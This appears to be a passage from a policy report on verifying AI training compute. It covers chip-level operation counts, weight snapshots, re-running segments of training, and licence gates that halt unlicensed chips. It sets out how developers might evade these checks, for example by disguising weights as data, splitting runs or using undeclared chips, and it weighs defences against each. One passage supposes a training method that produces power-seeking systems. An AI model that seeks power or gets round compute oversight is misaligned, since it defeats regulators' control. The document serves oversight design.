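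During a long message, a chip could keep computing after it has sent the log and include the new results in the rest of the message. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add an allowance for this work to the count it sends, and stop the message if the chip exceeds the allowance. The resulting error doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each session instead of adding counts from successive messages.

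Models trained on separate chips have separate logs. If the same chips train one model after another, the operator restarts them in between, and the new model's log starts from zero. A developer can also save a half-trained model, restart the chips and reload the weights. The count then continues correctly only if the weights are loaded with their certificate, because otherwise the interlock has no record of the earlier work.

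### Hiding earlier computation in outside data

Training requires a lot of data from outside the cluster, and a developer could hide the results of earlier computation in that data. Suppose the developer trains a model for 6 × 10^25 operations, restarts the chips and loads the weights disguised as training text. After another 6 × 10^25 operations, the certificate would show half the true total.

The disguised weights would be a small part of the data. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, compared with about 130 terabytes for a training set of 33 trillion tokens at roughly four bytes each. Petrie and Aarne suggest three defences.

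**Audited data.** The interlock logs a hash of all outside data. An auditor separately inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of random samples, and signs a list of the hashes of the data it has approved. Any logged hash that isn't on the auditor's list needs an explanation.

Random sampling can be an efficient way to find false records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of records are false. By the same formula, about 400 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one piece of the terabyte of disguised weights, assuming the auditor would recognise a disguised piece on sight. Text written by an earlier model would be much harder to spot, so the auditor would have to trace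 where it came from.

**Limits on unexplained data.** Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, but the log would record their running total. A small allowance, such as one gigabyte per run, would cover only a thousandth of the weights in the example.

The interlock would impose a delay by accepting unexplained data only if its hash had been on record for a set time, either with an auditor or on a public blockchain. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a system halts at 10^26 operations and imposes a three-month delay. They calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

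That is slightly off, because ten runs of 10^26 have only nine gaps between them. The developer would restart nine times and wait 27 months, plus the time the runs take. The 200,000 faster chips from an earlier example would need about two months for all ten runs, for a total of 29 months. The 20,000 H100s would need about 48 months, for a total of 75. The delay is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a developer with a fast cluster.

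A three-month delay on using unaudited data is a poor fit for domestic reporting. Crossing the American threshold triggers duties but doesn't halt the run. A developer who split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into two halves would have to wait only once, and each half would still appear to be below the threshold. The delay would also prevent honest developers from using newer data unless it had been audited. Audits are more useful because they can correct the count.

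Interlocks may not be needed to record outside data. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves, and the developer would keep the data and produce it when challenged. They have published only a design, but expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway works only if someone monitors the building to ensure that no data bypasses it. It also can't stop people hiding information in the free-form requests that users send to a model.

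The design is meant for international agreements, so it avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust, which adds much of its complexity. A national regulator could probably certify and seal a simpler device.

### What the count misses and what it adds

The distributed count can miss work that never leads to a message. Petrie and Aarne give the case of a failed attempt to generate synthetic reasoning examples. This gap is limited because a chip's count covers everything it has done since it was switched on. If one chip generates 100 samples and sends the best ten, the log includes the operations for all 100.

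But if 100 chips generate one sample each, and the 90 with poor samples restart without sending anything, the log would include only ten samples. In the earlier example of synthetic data, generating all the samples took 200 of every 260 operations, so the count would miss 90% of those 200, or 180 of the 260.

Under the European Commission's rules, those 180 operations would count if the data were private, but not if the whole experiment failed. The definition in California's law doesn't mention synthetic data. A regulator could find the missing work by comparing the certificates with the chips' own hourly readings, then asking the developer to explain the difference.

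The count can also be much too high when a large teacher model generates training data for a smaller student, because the teacher's outputs carry the log of its own training. A student trained with 3 × 10^25 operations on the outputs of a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 would have a certificate for at least 3.3 × 10^26. The Commission's rules exclude the teacher's training from the student's count. The regulator could subtract it because the log lists sessions separately, but would need to know which sessions trained the teacher. The higher figure would be useful if lawmakers decided to regulate students of very large models.

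### Would simpler records be enough?

One alternative is to keep a signed record of which chips were networked together, and Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure that could produce it. Before a job starts, the developer declares which chips will exchange data. The guarantee processor beside each chip requests approval from an outside server and receives the declared chips' public keys. The processor then encrypts its chip's outgoing data so that only those chips can read it, and the server keeps the list of declared chips.

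The regulator can add up the signed counts from the listed chips to get an upper limit for any run confined to that cluster during that period. The record also shows when the cluster changed. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of each chip's own.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that cluster management software already holds detailed information about how the chips are connected. This would be the easiest source to use if the operator cooperates, but it's unclear whether anyone could secure the software against tampering. Chips and network switches are harder to tamper with, but each holds information only about its immediate connections, so the regulator would have to reconstruct the network from many partial records. Operators of large clusters also regularly replace failed chips, so the record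 has to allow for substitutions.

Network records have two main weaknesses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could secretly pass results between clusters that the developer declared separate. The records also can't distinguish one long run from several shorter ones on the same chips.

Run identifiers would help the regulator tell consecutive runs apart. The developer would give each run a number, and the chips' firmware would include it in every signed reading. The regulator could then add up the readings for each run. These totals would also support the itemised accounts that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends. The developer would also declare a hash of the weights at the start and end of each run. If a run continued from an earlier one, its starting hash would normally match the earlier run's ending hash.

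A chip can't verify that the developer has used the right identifier for a run. Changing a single weight also changes the hash of the saved weights, so different hashes don't prove that two runs are unrelated. An inspector would have to compare the weights. Identifiers still help because the developer has to commit to an account of each run while it is happening, and can't rearrange the totals later to stay below the threshold.

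The distributed count is stronger in principle because it doesn't rely on the developer's labels, but it can detect a disguised continuation only if someone audits the outside data. A regulator that has to send auditors anyway could have them check the starting weights of each declared run, which needs no interlocks. Signed chip totals combined with network records and run identifiers therefore look like the better choice for domestic use. The distributed count makes more sense between rival states, where inspectors may get much less access to data and staff.

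### Training spread across sites

Network records are most useful when all the chips in a run have to share a fast network. Conventional training requires this because the chips exchange results after every step. Newer methods loosen the requirement by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews recent progress in distributed training. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) synchronises one part of the model at a time while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) can mix different types of chips and keep going when some fail. The largest published run using this family of methods is Covenant-72B (2026), a model with 72.7 billion weights trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, so they lost little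 time to slow connections. But the run used about a twentieth of the operations needed to reach the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of those needed to reach the American one.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear whether low-communication methods could match conventional training at the frontier, and Covenant-72B is too small to settle the question. The paper distinguishes decentralised training of that kind from training across several large data centres. Training across large data centres is probably more relevant to a company that mostly obeys the law. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI judged it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total.

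For a run like that, separate network records from 23 sites would show 23 clusters, each with a fraction of the operations. The records would have to include the links between sites, even slow ones. Run identifiers would be simpler, since the developer could use the same number at every site and the regulator would add up the readings as before. A developer that rented from several cloud providers could also use one number across all of them.

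The distributed count would also work over any distance, because the log travels with the data. But it would need interlocks at every site, and training methods that can mix chip types make it easier to include older chips without them. Those chips' results would enter the log as unexplained data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that delaying outside data by even a few seconds might hinder attempts to combine separate clusters secretly. That now looks optimistic, because Rahman found in a model that ordinary network delays have no significant effect on low-communication training, where sending each update takes far longer than the delay.

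Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed every existing threshold with hardware spread across small, unregistered sites, though at much greater expense. His main remedies are a registry of chips and rewards for whistleblowers, since a dispersed run needs more hardware and staff than a central one. A registry would also make run identifiers more useful, because the regulator could ask for readings from every chip a company owns in the country and question any without an identifier.

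## How could an inspector check a training run afterwards?

Operation totals and run identifiers show how much work a developer's chips did, but the regulator still has only the developer's word for what the work was. An inspector can test that account later if the chips saved traces of the models they trained and the developer kept enough records to repeat parts of the training. Several proposals build on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

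### Snapshots on the chip and a transcript at the developer

The scheme relies on weight snapshots, each a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment of training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip saves only the part it holds.

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. Random timing stops the developer from swapping in other weights just beforehand.
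2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server the regulator trusts.
3. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and full snapshots of the model at regular intervals.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
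5. For each hash, the developer produces the matching weights and the transcript of the run they came from.
6. The inspector re-runs parts of the transcript to check that it is genuine, then works out the training compute from it.

This could expose the developer in the earlier example that reported 80 per cent of its chips' work as serving users when 80 per cent was training. Weights change at every step of training but stay fixed while a finished model serves users. Three-quarters of the chip time labelled as serving was training, so two random snapshots from that time would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one from the hidden run.

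Shavit offers a high-level design and lists its gaps. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, but different programs store them in different places. It also can't easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from saving snapshots, and a developer could train on those exempt chips.

### How many chips must the inspector examine?

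The inspector needs to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. Suppose a share q of the developer's chips took part in the run, and each of those has a probability w of holding a snapshot from it. To succeed with probability p, the inspector must examine

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × w)

In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and carries out a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. The run occupies about 4,030 chips for a year at full 16-bit speed, so q is about 0.04. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month, so w is 0.95. The inspector must examine about 60 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of success.

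A snapshot from before the run passed the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the developer can say it stopped training there. Shavit's formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the size entered in it. To catch runs that reach the American threshold of 10^26, the regulator would enter 5 × 10^25. For a developer with 50,000 chips, that gives about 76 inspections a year. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would need more chips, so about 30 inspections would be enough.

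Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer avoid detection, because the inspector draws more samples while the run lasts. The chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Small runs are harder to detect. To catch one the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 operations), the inspector would have to examine about 24,300 of the 100,000 chips every year.

A 90 per cent chance of detection should be more than enough to deter what Shavit calls a covert adversary, a party that breaks a rule only if it expects not to be caught.

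### What re-running a segment proves

To check a segment, the inspector starts from one full snapshot, trains on the listed data with the listed code, and compares the result with the next snapshot. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this method to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a model. A match shows that the declared work leads from the first snapshot to the second, so the inspector can estimate how many operations the segment took.

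A match doesn't show where the first snapshot came from, so a developer could still split a long run in two by declaring half-trained weights to be a random starting point. Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate starting weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed. The inspector could then regenerate the weights and detect a split that run identifiers would miss.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested several forgeries on a language model with 124 million weights. In one forgery, the developer joins the start of one run to the end of another, which produces a suspicious jump in the weights. They also found that a model performs unusually well on the data it was just trained on, so an inspector can test whether each snapshot fits the data that supposedly came before it. These tests used about 1.3 per cent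 of the original training compute.

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the inspector has no copy of that data to test. Re-running a segment reveals undeclared data, but only if the inspector picks a segment that used it. This is a serious weakness when looking for a backdoor, because a few documents are enough to create one. It matters less for a compute threshold, because a developer that hides a large share of its compute has to hide a lot of training. If a tenth of the segments contain undeclared work, re-running 22 chosen at random gives a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of those segments.

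The compute needed for the check depends on how often the developer saves full snapshots. With daily snapshots of a 100-day run, each segment is 1 per cent of the run, so re-running 22 segments would take 22 per cent of the original compute. Hourly snapshots would cut that to under 1 per cent, but 2,400 copies of a model with 500 billion weights take up at least 2.4 petabytes. To avoid this trade-off, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run the chosen segment on its own cluster and save more closely spaced snapshots, so that the inspector can check a small part of the segment.

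Reinforcement learning is harder to check. Choi and colleagues make forgery difficult by having the developer fix the order of the data before training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes the same limit. An inspector could presumably still re-run the weight adjustments on the model's saved attempts, though the developer would have more freedom to choose data that fits a false account. This is a big gap in the research, given how much compute now goes into reinforcement learning.

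### Why repeated training doesn't match exactly

Chips round the result of each operation, so the order of additions affects the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Over many training steps, the small differences grow.

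An inspector can allow for this by accepting any result within a set tolerance, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does in a system for checking fine-tuning done by an outside provider. But a forged result can also pass if it falls within the tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded that nobody can make proof-of-learning provably secure without a better understanding of how training works.

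The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable. In 2024 this worked only for small models. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU for models of up to 117 million weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, later trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can repeat any step of the run exactly on an ordinary computer. However, on 48 H100s their method was about five times slower than well-optimised training. A frontier developer would probably not accept that slowdown to support a compute report.

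Getting the same result twice on the same type of chip adds much less overhead. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard practice in industry. The repeatable version of one widely used routine still runs up to 37.9 per cent slower, although the method in *DASH* recovers part of the lost speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have extended exact repetition to reinforcement learning, and calls it a tractable engineering problem.

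A domestic inspector can use the same type of chip as the developer, so results don't need to be repeatable across different hardware. Even an approximate match is probably good enough for checking compute. Choi and colleagues could detect fairly small amounts of added data by re-running the right segment of training, despite rounding noise.

### Signed training records and zero-knowledge proofs

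In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present software that records a training run as it happens. It takes a fingerprint of the weights at every step, adds it to a signed chain of records, and replays about 1 per cent of steps, chosen at random. For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, this lengthened training by at most 19 per cent. The software almost always caught undeclared data when there was enough of it to affect the model.

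The weak point is that the signing software runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge what this software does or copy its code, which is a strong assumption to make about an AI company. It would be better to base the signatures on a key inside the chip, and this is probably the clearest case in this research for a hardware feature.

With a zero-knowledge proof, an inspector would not need to re-run any of the training. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything about its private inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving the roughly 81,000 steps of the OPEN-1B run would take more than two years, even if its steps were no harder to prove than the image model's.

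Liang and colleagues therefore prove only how well a finished model performs on a test. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. This could help with testing capabilities, but it doesn't show how much compute was used to train the model.

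*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes limited forms of fine-tuning as the natural place to start proving training itself, because they change only a small add-on to the model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic, titling their paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A regulator that can demand the files has little reason to wait to find out whether such proofs can work for frontier training.

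### Where to keep the record

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to hold logs like these, which suit compute rules to different degrees.

| Way of holding the record | Main advantage | Main drawback for compute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Routine submission to the regulator | The regulator can find a false report early, or check a licence during the run | The regulator holds valuable secrets, and audits take skilled engineers a lot of time |
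| Release after a set delay | The secrets have lost some of their value | The regulator may learn of a violation only after the model's release |
| Local storage, opened after an incident or by court order | Few outsiders ever see the record | A false report causes no visible incident, so nobody may ever look |

The last option works like an aircraft's flight recorder, which investigators read after a crash. That makes sense for crashes because everyone notices them, but nothing so visible happens when a company understates its compute. A court would also want some grounds for suspicion before ordering the company to open the record.

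A regulator could collect the hashes and have the developer keep the transcript for a period set by law. The hashes are tiny and reveal almost nothing, so the chips could send them in routinely with their operation totals. If 20,000 chips each save a snapshot every ten days for 100 days, they produce about 200,000 hashes, or 6.4 megabytes at 32 bytes each. The regulator would ask for parts of the transcript in random audits and after an incident. A developer that had deleted or altered the files could not produce ones that match the hashes the regulator already held.

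### Protecting trade secrets

The transcript contains the code, data and weights, which is nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. A government office with copies from every leading developer would be an obvious target for hackers. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use careless designs for surveillance.

Sending hashes first and files only on demand addresses much of this, since the regulator never builds up a large archive. Shavit also proposes re-running segments on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The regulator supplies the hashes and the developer supplies the files. The cluster checks that they match, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only "passed" or "failed". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, also proposes checking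 random samples of records in isolated facilities.

Automated checks could also limit what people see. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could search the logs for disguised work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic that used code all the parties could inspect. A false alarm could force the developer to reveal its real workload to clear itself.

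A domestic regulator that can compel documents and question staff needs the hashes and access to the files on request. It can force a company to hand over a transcript, but its legal powers can't show that the transcript is genuine. The hashes fix the transcript's contents before the company knows what an inspector will ask for. The regulator doesn't need a neutral cluster, because inspectors could supervise the re-run on the developer's own chips and use attestation to confirm what software the chips run. With 20,000 chips, repeating 22 one-hour segments would take less than a day.

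Automated checks that report only pass or fail would be convenient for routine screening, but a regulator that wants to fine a company needs evidence a court can examine. These checks would also mark innocent mismatches as failures, whereas engineers can explain, for example, that a snapshot was corrupted or that someone changed a setting halfway through the run.

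## Should a chip block an unlicensed run or only record it?

Signed counts and weight snapshots help a regulator find out about an unlicensed run, but they don't stop one. A licence gate could, because it slows or stops any chip without a valid operating licence, which is a signed and usually time-limited authorisation. For a company that has a known address and mostly obeys the law, a log is probably enough to enforce rules about individual runs. A gate is easier to defend for the narrower purpose of making sure that every chip's log reaches the regulator.

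### How a licence gate works

Researchers at RAND proposed the idea under the name "offline licensing". O'Gara and colleagues describe its three parts as a licence that sets an allowance, a meter that counts use, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip once the allowance is gone. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that runs in firmware:

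1. The regulator writes a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an amount of use, such as 10^15 clock cycles (about a week's work for an H100). It signs the file with its private key.
2. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The file can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection.
3. The firmware checks the signature against the regulator's public key. It also checks that the ID matches the chip and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. The owner therefore can't share a licence between chips or use it twice.
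4. The firmware records the licence number, adds the amount to the chip's allowance and lets the chip work.
5. The allowance falls with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

Other designs differ in where the check happens and how much they slow an unlicensed chip. In RAND's scheme, as Ansari reports it, a chip without a licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations. CNAS would put the check in a dedicated security module, which would also prevent the chip from running on out-of-date firmware. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of tiny security blocks, so an owner trying to bypass it would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

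In all of these designs, the regulator stops a chip by not renewing its licence, rather than by sending an "off" command. Petrie chose this approach because no signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded building. The drawback is that the chip can keep running until it uses up its remaining allowance. In a week, the 20,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10^24 operations. The cluster of 200,000 faster chips from an earlier example would perform 1.2 × 10^26, enough to finish a run above the American threshold on licences it already held. An owner that had stockpiled licences could continue for longer, so Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

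Daily licences would let the regulator stop a run sooner, but the firmware has to record each licence permanently, and a chip has few spare fuses for this. If the regulator instead signs each licence for a fresh random number, as in Petrie's security blocks, the chip needs no permanent records, but it needs a new reply from the regulator at every restart.

### A licence for a chip is not a permit for a run

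An operating licence covers the use of one chip, but a training licence covers a run across thousands of chips. Suppose a developer with 50,000 chips has permission for one run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 20,000 of them. The other 30,000 serve customers and also have valid operating licences, so none of them will stop if the developer secretly uses them for a second run. If the regulator learns of the unlicensed run but not which chips are doing it, it can stop the run only by letting all 50,000 operating licences lapse, which would also end the approved run and cut off the customers.

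Limiting how many chips can work together is one way to connect the two kinds of licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", in which chips communicate at high speed only within a group chosen in advance, and an "adjustable cap", which a regulator can raise or lower. The adjustable cap suits a training licence better because the regulator would raise it for a developer that obtained one. A cap of 3,000 H100s would keep any one cluster below 10^26 operations in a year, even at full 16-bit speed. For B200s using 8-bit arithmetic, the cap would have to be about 700. Serving a finished model usually takes far fewer linked chips, so most commercial work could continue under the cap.

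A cap on cluster size is also fairly easy to get around. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass averaged training results between supposedly separate clusters, and that chips could exchange data through their host computers instead of their direct links. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative and cites a warning that progress in distributed training makes their long-term usefulness doubtful.

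A more direct check would use Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming an encrypted cluster, in which an outside server records which chips are working together. The server could also withhold the keys until the developer showed a training licence, and set a time limit on its approval. This would block an unlicensed run before it starts, but it requires a guarantee processor beside every chip.

The time limit would control the size of the run only loosely. At 40 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H100s need 289 days to perform the approved 2 × 10^26 operations. At full 16-bit speed, they could perform 4.9 × 10^26 in the same period. A limit of 117 days would prevent the chips from exceeding the approved total, but an honest developer running at 40 per cent utilisation would have to stop at about 8 × 10^25.

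The regulator could instead issue an allowance for each run. Every operating licence would carry the run's identifier, and the allowances would add up to the approved total, 10^22 operations per chip in this example. However, a developer could train a model with an allowance issued for serving customers. Petrie suggests that future security blocks might permit computation only with specific model weights. A licence tied to a finished model would then let the chips serve it but not train it, because training changes the weights. He offers this only as future work, and it isn't clear how such a small circuit would recognise the weights.

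Petrie and Aarne's distributed count could enforce a limit on a run without relying on labels, since each interlock could halt its chip once the combined total reached 10^26. But nobody has built that either. For now, a gate can enforce rules about who uses chips, but the regulator still needs a log to find out which runs the chips were used for.

### How gates and logs fail

| Problem | Licence gate | Signed log |
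|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stop | A lost licence or software fault can halt an approved run | Chips keep working while the regulator sorts out the error |
| Undetected violation | Possible if the chips hold licences for other work | Possible if some chips send no readings or nobody examines them |
| Outage at the regulator | Chips stop when their allowances run out | Readings arrive late |
| Theft of signing keys | A thief with the regulator's key can issue unlimited licences | A thief with one chip's key can forge only that chip's readings |
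| Abuse by officials | Halting a company's work by withholding renewals | Leaking or misusing what the log reveals |
| Harm before detection | Limited if the gate blocks the run at the start; otherwise continues until the allowance runs out | Continues until the regulator reads the log and gets the run stopped |
| Physical protection | Must withstand an owner that openly defies it | Must leave evidence if the owner interferes |

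Occasional wrongful stops would be a fairly small problem. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. At that rate, a run would have about 860 interruptions in 100 days. If one in a billion of the 40 million daily licences for Petrie's security blocks failed, and each failure stopped the run, there would be four more interruptions over the same period.

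A fault that affects every chip at once would be much worse. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. The regulator's public key is also built into the blocks' silicon, so if an attacker destroyed every copy of the matching private key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie's precautions include backup keys in several places and licences that last for days. In an emergency, someone could deliver licences by satellite or carry them in on a storage device.

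Splitting the signing power among several bodies makes licences harder to forge but makes it easier for refusals or outages to stop the chips. If a licence needs signatures from k of n bodies, a thief must steal k keys, but n − k + 1 bodies can stop the chips by refusing to sign or going offline. For example, if four of five bodies must sign, a thief needs four keys, but any two bodies can block a licence. Chips that only log runs avoid this trade-off because they keep working even if a signature is missing.

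Officials could misuse a gate just by withholding a renewal. To order a company to stop training, they would have to issue the order and defend it in court. If they withhold a renewal, the company has to go to court itself, and has only until its allowance runs out. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke, but they find it hard to set, because a high minimum leaves the gate with little effect and a low one barely protects the owner. RAND's 1 per cent would be far too low for a company that depends on its chips.

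### Why a gate needs stronger protection

A log can be useful even if the chip's owner can break it, as long as the damage is detectable. If a company opens its chips to change the readings, an inspector who finds the marks has evidence of an offence. If the company stops sending readings, the regulator has a reason to visit.

A mechanism that blocks unlicensed runs has to work even when the chip's owner doesn't mind being caught. If a company openly removes it, evidence of the removal won't slow the chips down. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider evidence of tampering enough for checking past use, but to control future use they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the controls.

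Strong gates are harder to justify for domestic use. Their extra protection matters mainly against an owner that openly defies the government, and a national government can send the police to that company's data centre or have its electricity cut off. A weaker gate would still deter a company that fears getting caught, but so would a log. Strong gates are easier to justify for chips that have been stolen or moved abroad, which may be out of reach of the courts.

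### Could a court order come too late?

The best argument for blocking unlicensed runs is that some harm from training may be irreversible. A developer can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it, or a thief can copy the weights, and a fine won't undo either. Petrie gives the example of a leading developer discovering that a common training method produces power-seeking systems capable of developing biological weapons. A government might then want every developer to stop within days, including any it didn't know were using the method. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use even after customers have the chips.

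The ability to pause training would be valuable in an emergency, but it is a weak reason to gate ordinary runs. Crossing 10^26 operations harms nobody in itself. A pause would also help only if the danger became clear during training and officials were willing to halt a company's harmless work along with the dangerous run.

In most other cases, a regulator can order a known company to stop and use its log to check that it has. If the regulator receives readings weekly and needs two weeks to obtain a court order, an unlicensed run could continue for up to three weeks. In that time, a run on 20,000 H100s would perform at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is 15 per cent of the American threshold. A run on the 200,000 faster chips could perform 3.6 × 10^26, passing the threshold well before the order came.

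Weekly operating licences would also be too slow to stop that cluster in time. The regulator would need to approve the cluster before training started, or receive daily readings and be able to get an order within a day or two. A legal duty to notify the regulator before training would also help, because a large cluster running without a notice would attract attention on the first day.

### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

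NVIDIA, which would have to build many of these gates, has publicly rejected them. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded with a blog post in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that a US bill, the Chip Security Act, proposed requiring security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. NVIDIA therefore had commercial reasons to reassure foreign buyers, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

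NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in shut-off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point of failure in chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. The post also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government project that provided encryption but gave officials a way to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

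Part of this objection doesn't apply to licence gates. NVIDIA opposes controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but a licence gate could be a published condition of sale. CNAS argued in January 2024 that chips can be governed without secret monitoring or back doors, and proposed limiting operating licences mainly to data-centre AI chips. That would exclude most of the medical and transport equipment on NVIDIA's list. The Clipper comparison is also imperfect because a licence gate doesn't need to hold keys to anyone's data, but Clipper does show that a security feature designed for the government can have flaws.

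The single point of failure is harder to dismiss. With Petrie's thousands of blocks, no one fault would let an owner unlock the whole chip, but all the blocks still depend on the organisation that signs the licences. There is no "off" command for a hacker to send, but a hacker could still stop the chips by keeping that organisation offline until the chips' allowances ran out. Dividing the signing power doesn't solve this, for the reason given earlier.

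Chip companies have restricted their own products before. Petrie mentions limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, although those didn't involve a regulator renewing licences. Intel On Demand came closer by selling customers licences to unlock features in Intel's server processors. Ansari cites it as a precedent, as do O'Gara and colleagues. But 3DTested's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* reports that Intel has archived the project's public code and removed most of its documents. On Demand shows that a company can build such a lock, but it is poor evidence that customers will accept one.

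NVIDIA's post objects to a shut-off but supports open software for diagnostics and performance monitoring when customers know about it and consent. A signed operation count would go further than such software, especially if the law required it, but it would not conflict with the company's objection to a shut-off. A regulator that needs NVIDIA's help would probably get a recording feature sooner than a blocking one.

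### Making renewal depend on reporting

There is a middle course in which the chip keeps a log and its operating licence is renewed only if the log arrives. CNAS suggests operating licences for cases where a chip's user refuses a legally required check, and Petrie and Aarne describe making renewal depend on auditors receiving evidence about how the chip was used. For domestic reporting, it could work like this:

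1. Each chip signs regular readings with its operation count and run identifier, and the developer sends them to the regulator.
2. A server checks that the signatures are valid and that no readings are missing.
3. If the record is complete, the server automatically signs a new operating licence lasting, say, three months.
4. If readings are missing, the developer gets a warning and time to supply them or explain the gap. After that, the chip slows down until the developer complies.

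The main benefit of blocking unlicensed runs is a complete record. With an ordinary log, the 30,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example could run indefinitely without reporting anything. If they needed operating licences, the developer would have to put them on the regulator's list to keep using them, and the regulator could then see if they stopped reporting. A hidden fleet that started with a three-month allowance could perform 9.3 × 10^25 operations before the allowance ran out, slightly less than the American threshold, so new chips should leave the factory with much smaller allowances. Older chips without gates would remain outside the system.

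Conditional renewal also helps keep the meters accurate. A licence can require a minimum firmware version, so a developer can't keep using an old version with a known flaw in its counter. Petrie and Aarne point out that the length of the licence determines how long an owner can put off such an update. Three months is a long wait for an urgent repair, but much shorter licences would burden operators and make outages more dangerous.

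Isolated data centres could receive licences over a one-way link that lets no data out, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. The readings would still have to leave the site, so staff could carry them out on a storage device after checking that they contained nothing else.

The law should allow the regulator to refuse renewal without a court order only when readings are missing or invalid. If a complete log shows an unlicensed run, the regulator should take the company to court and keep renewing the chips' licences in the meantime. A judge could then order the regulator to withhold renewals if the company ignored an order to stop. This would limit officials' power over a company that reports properly, although the risks from stolen keys and faulty firmware would remain.

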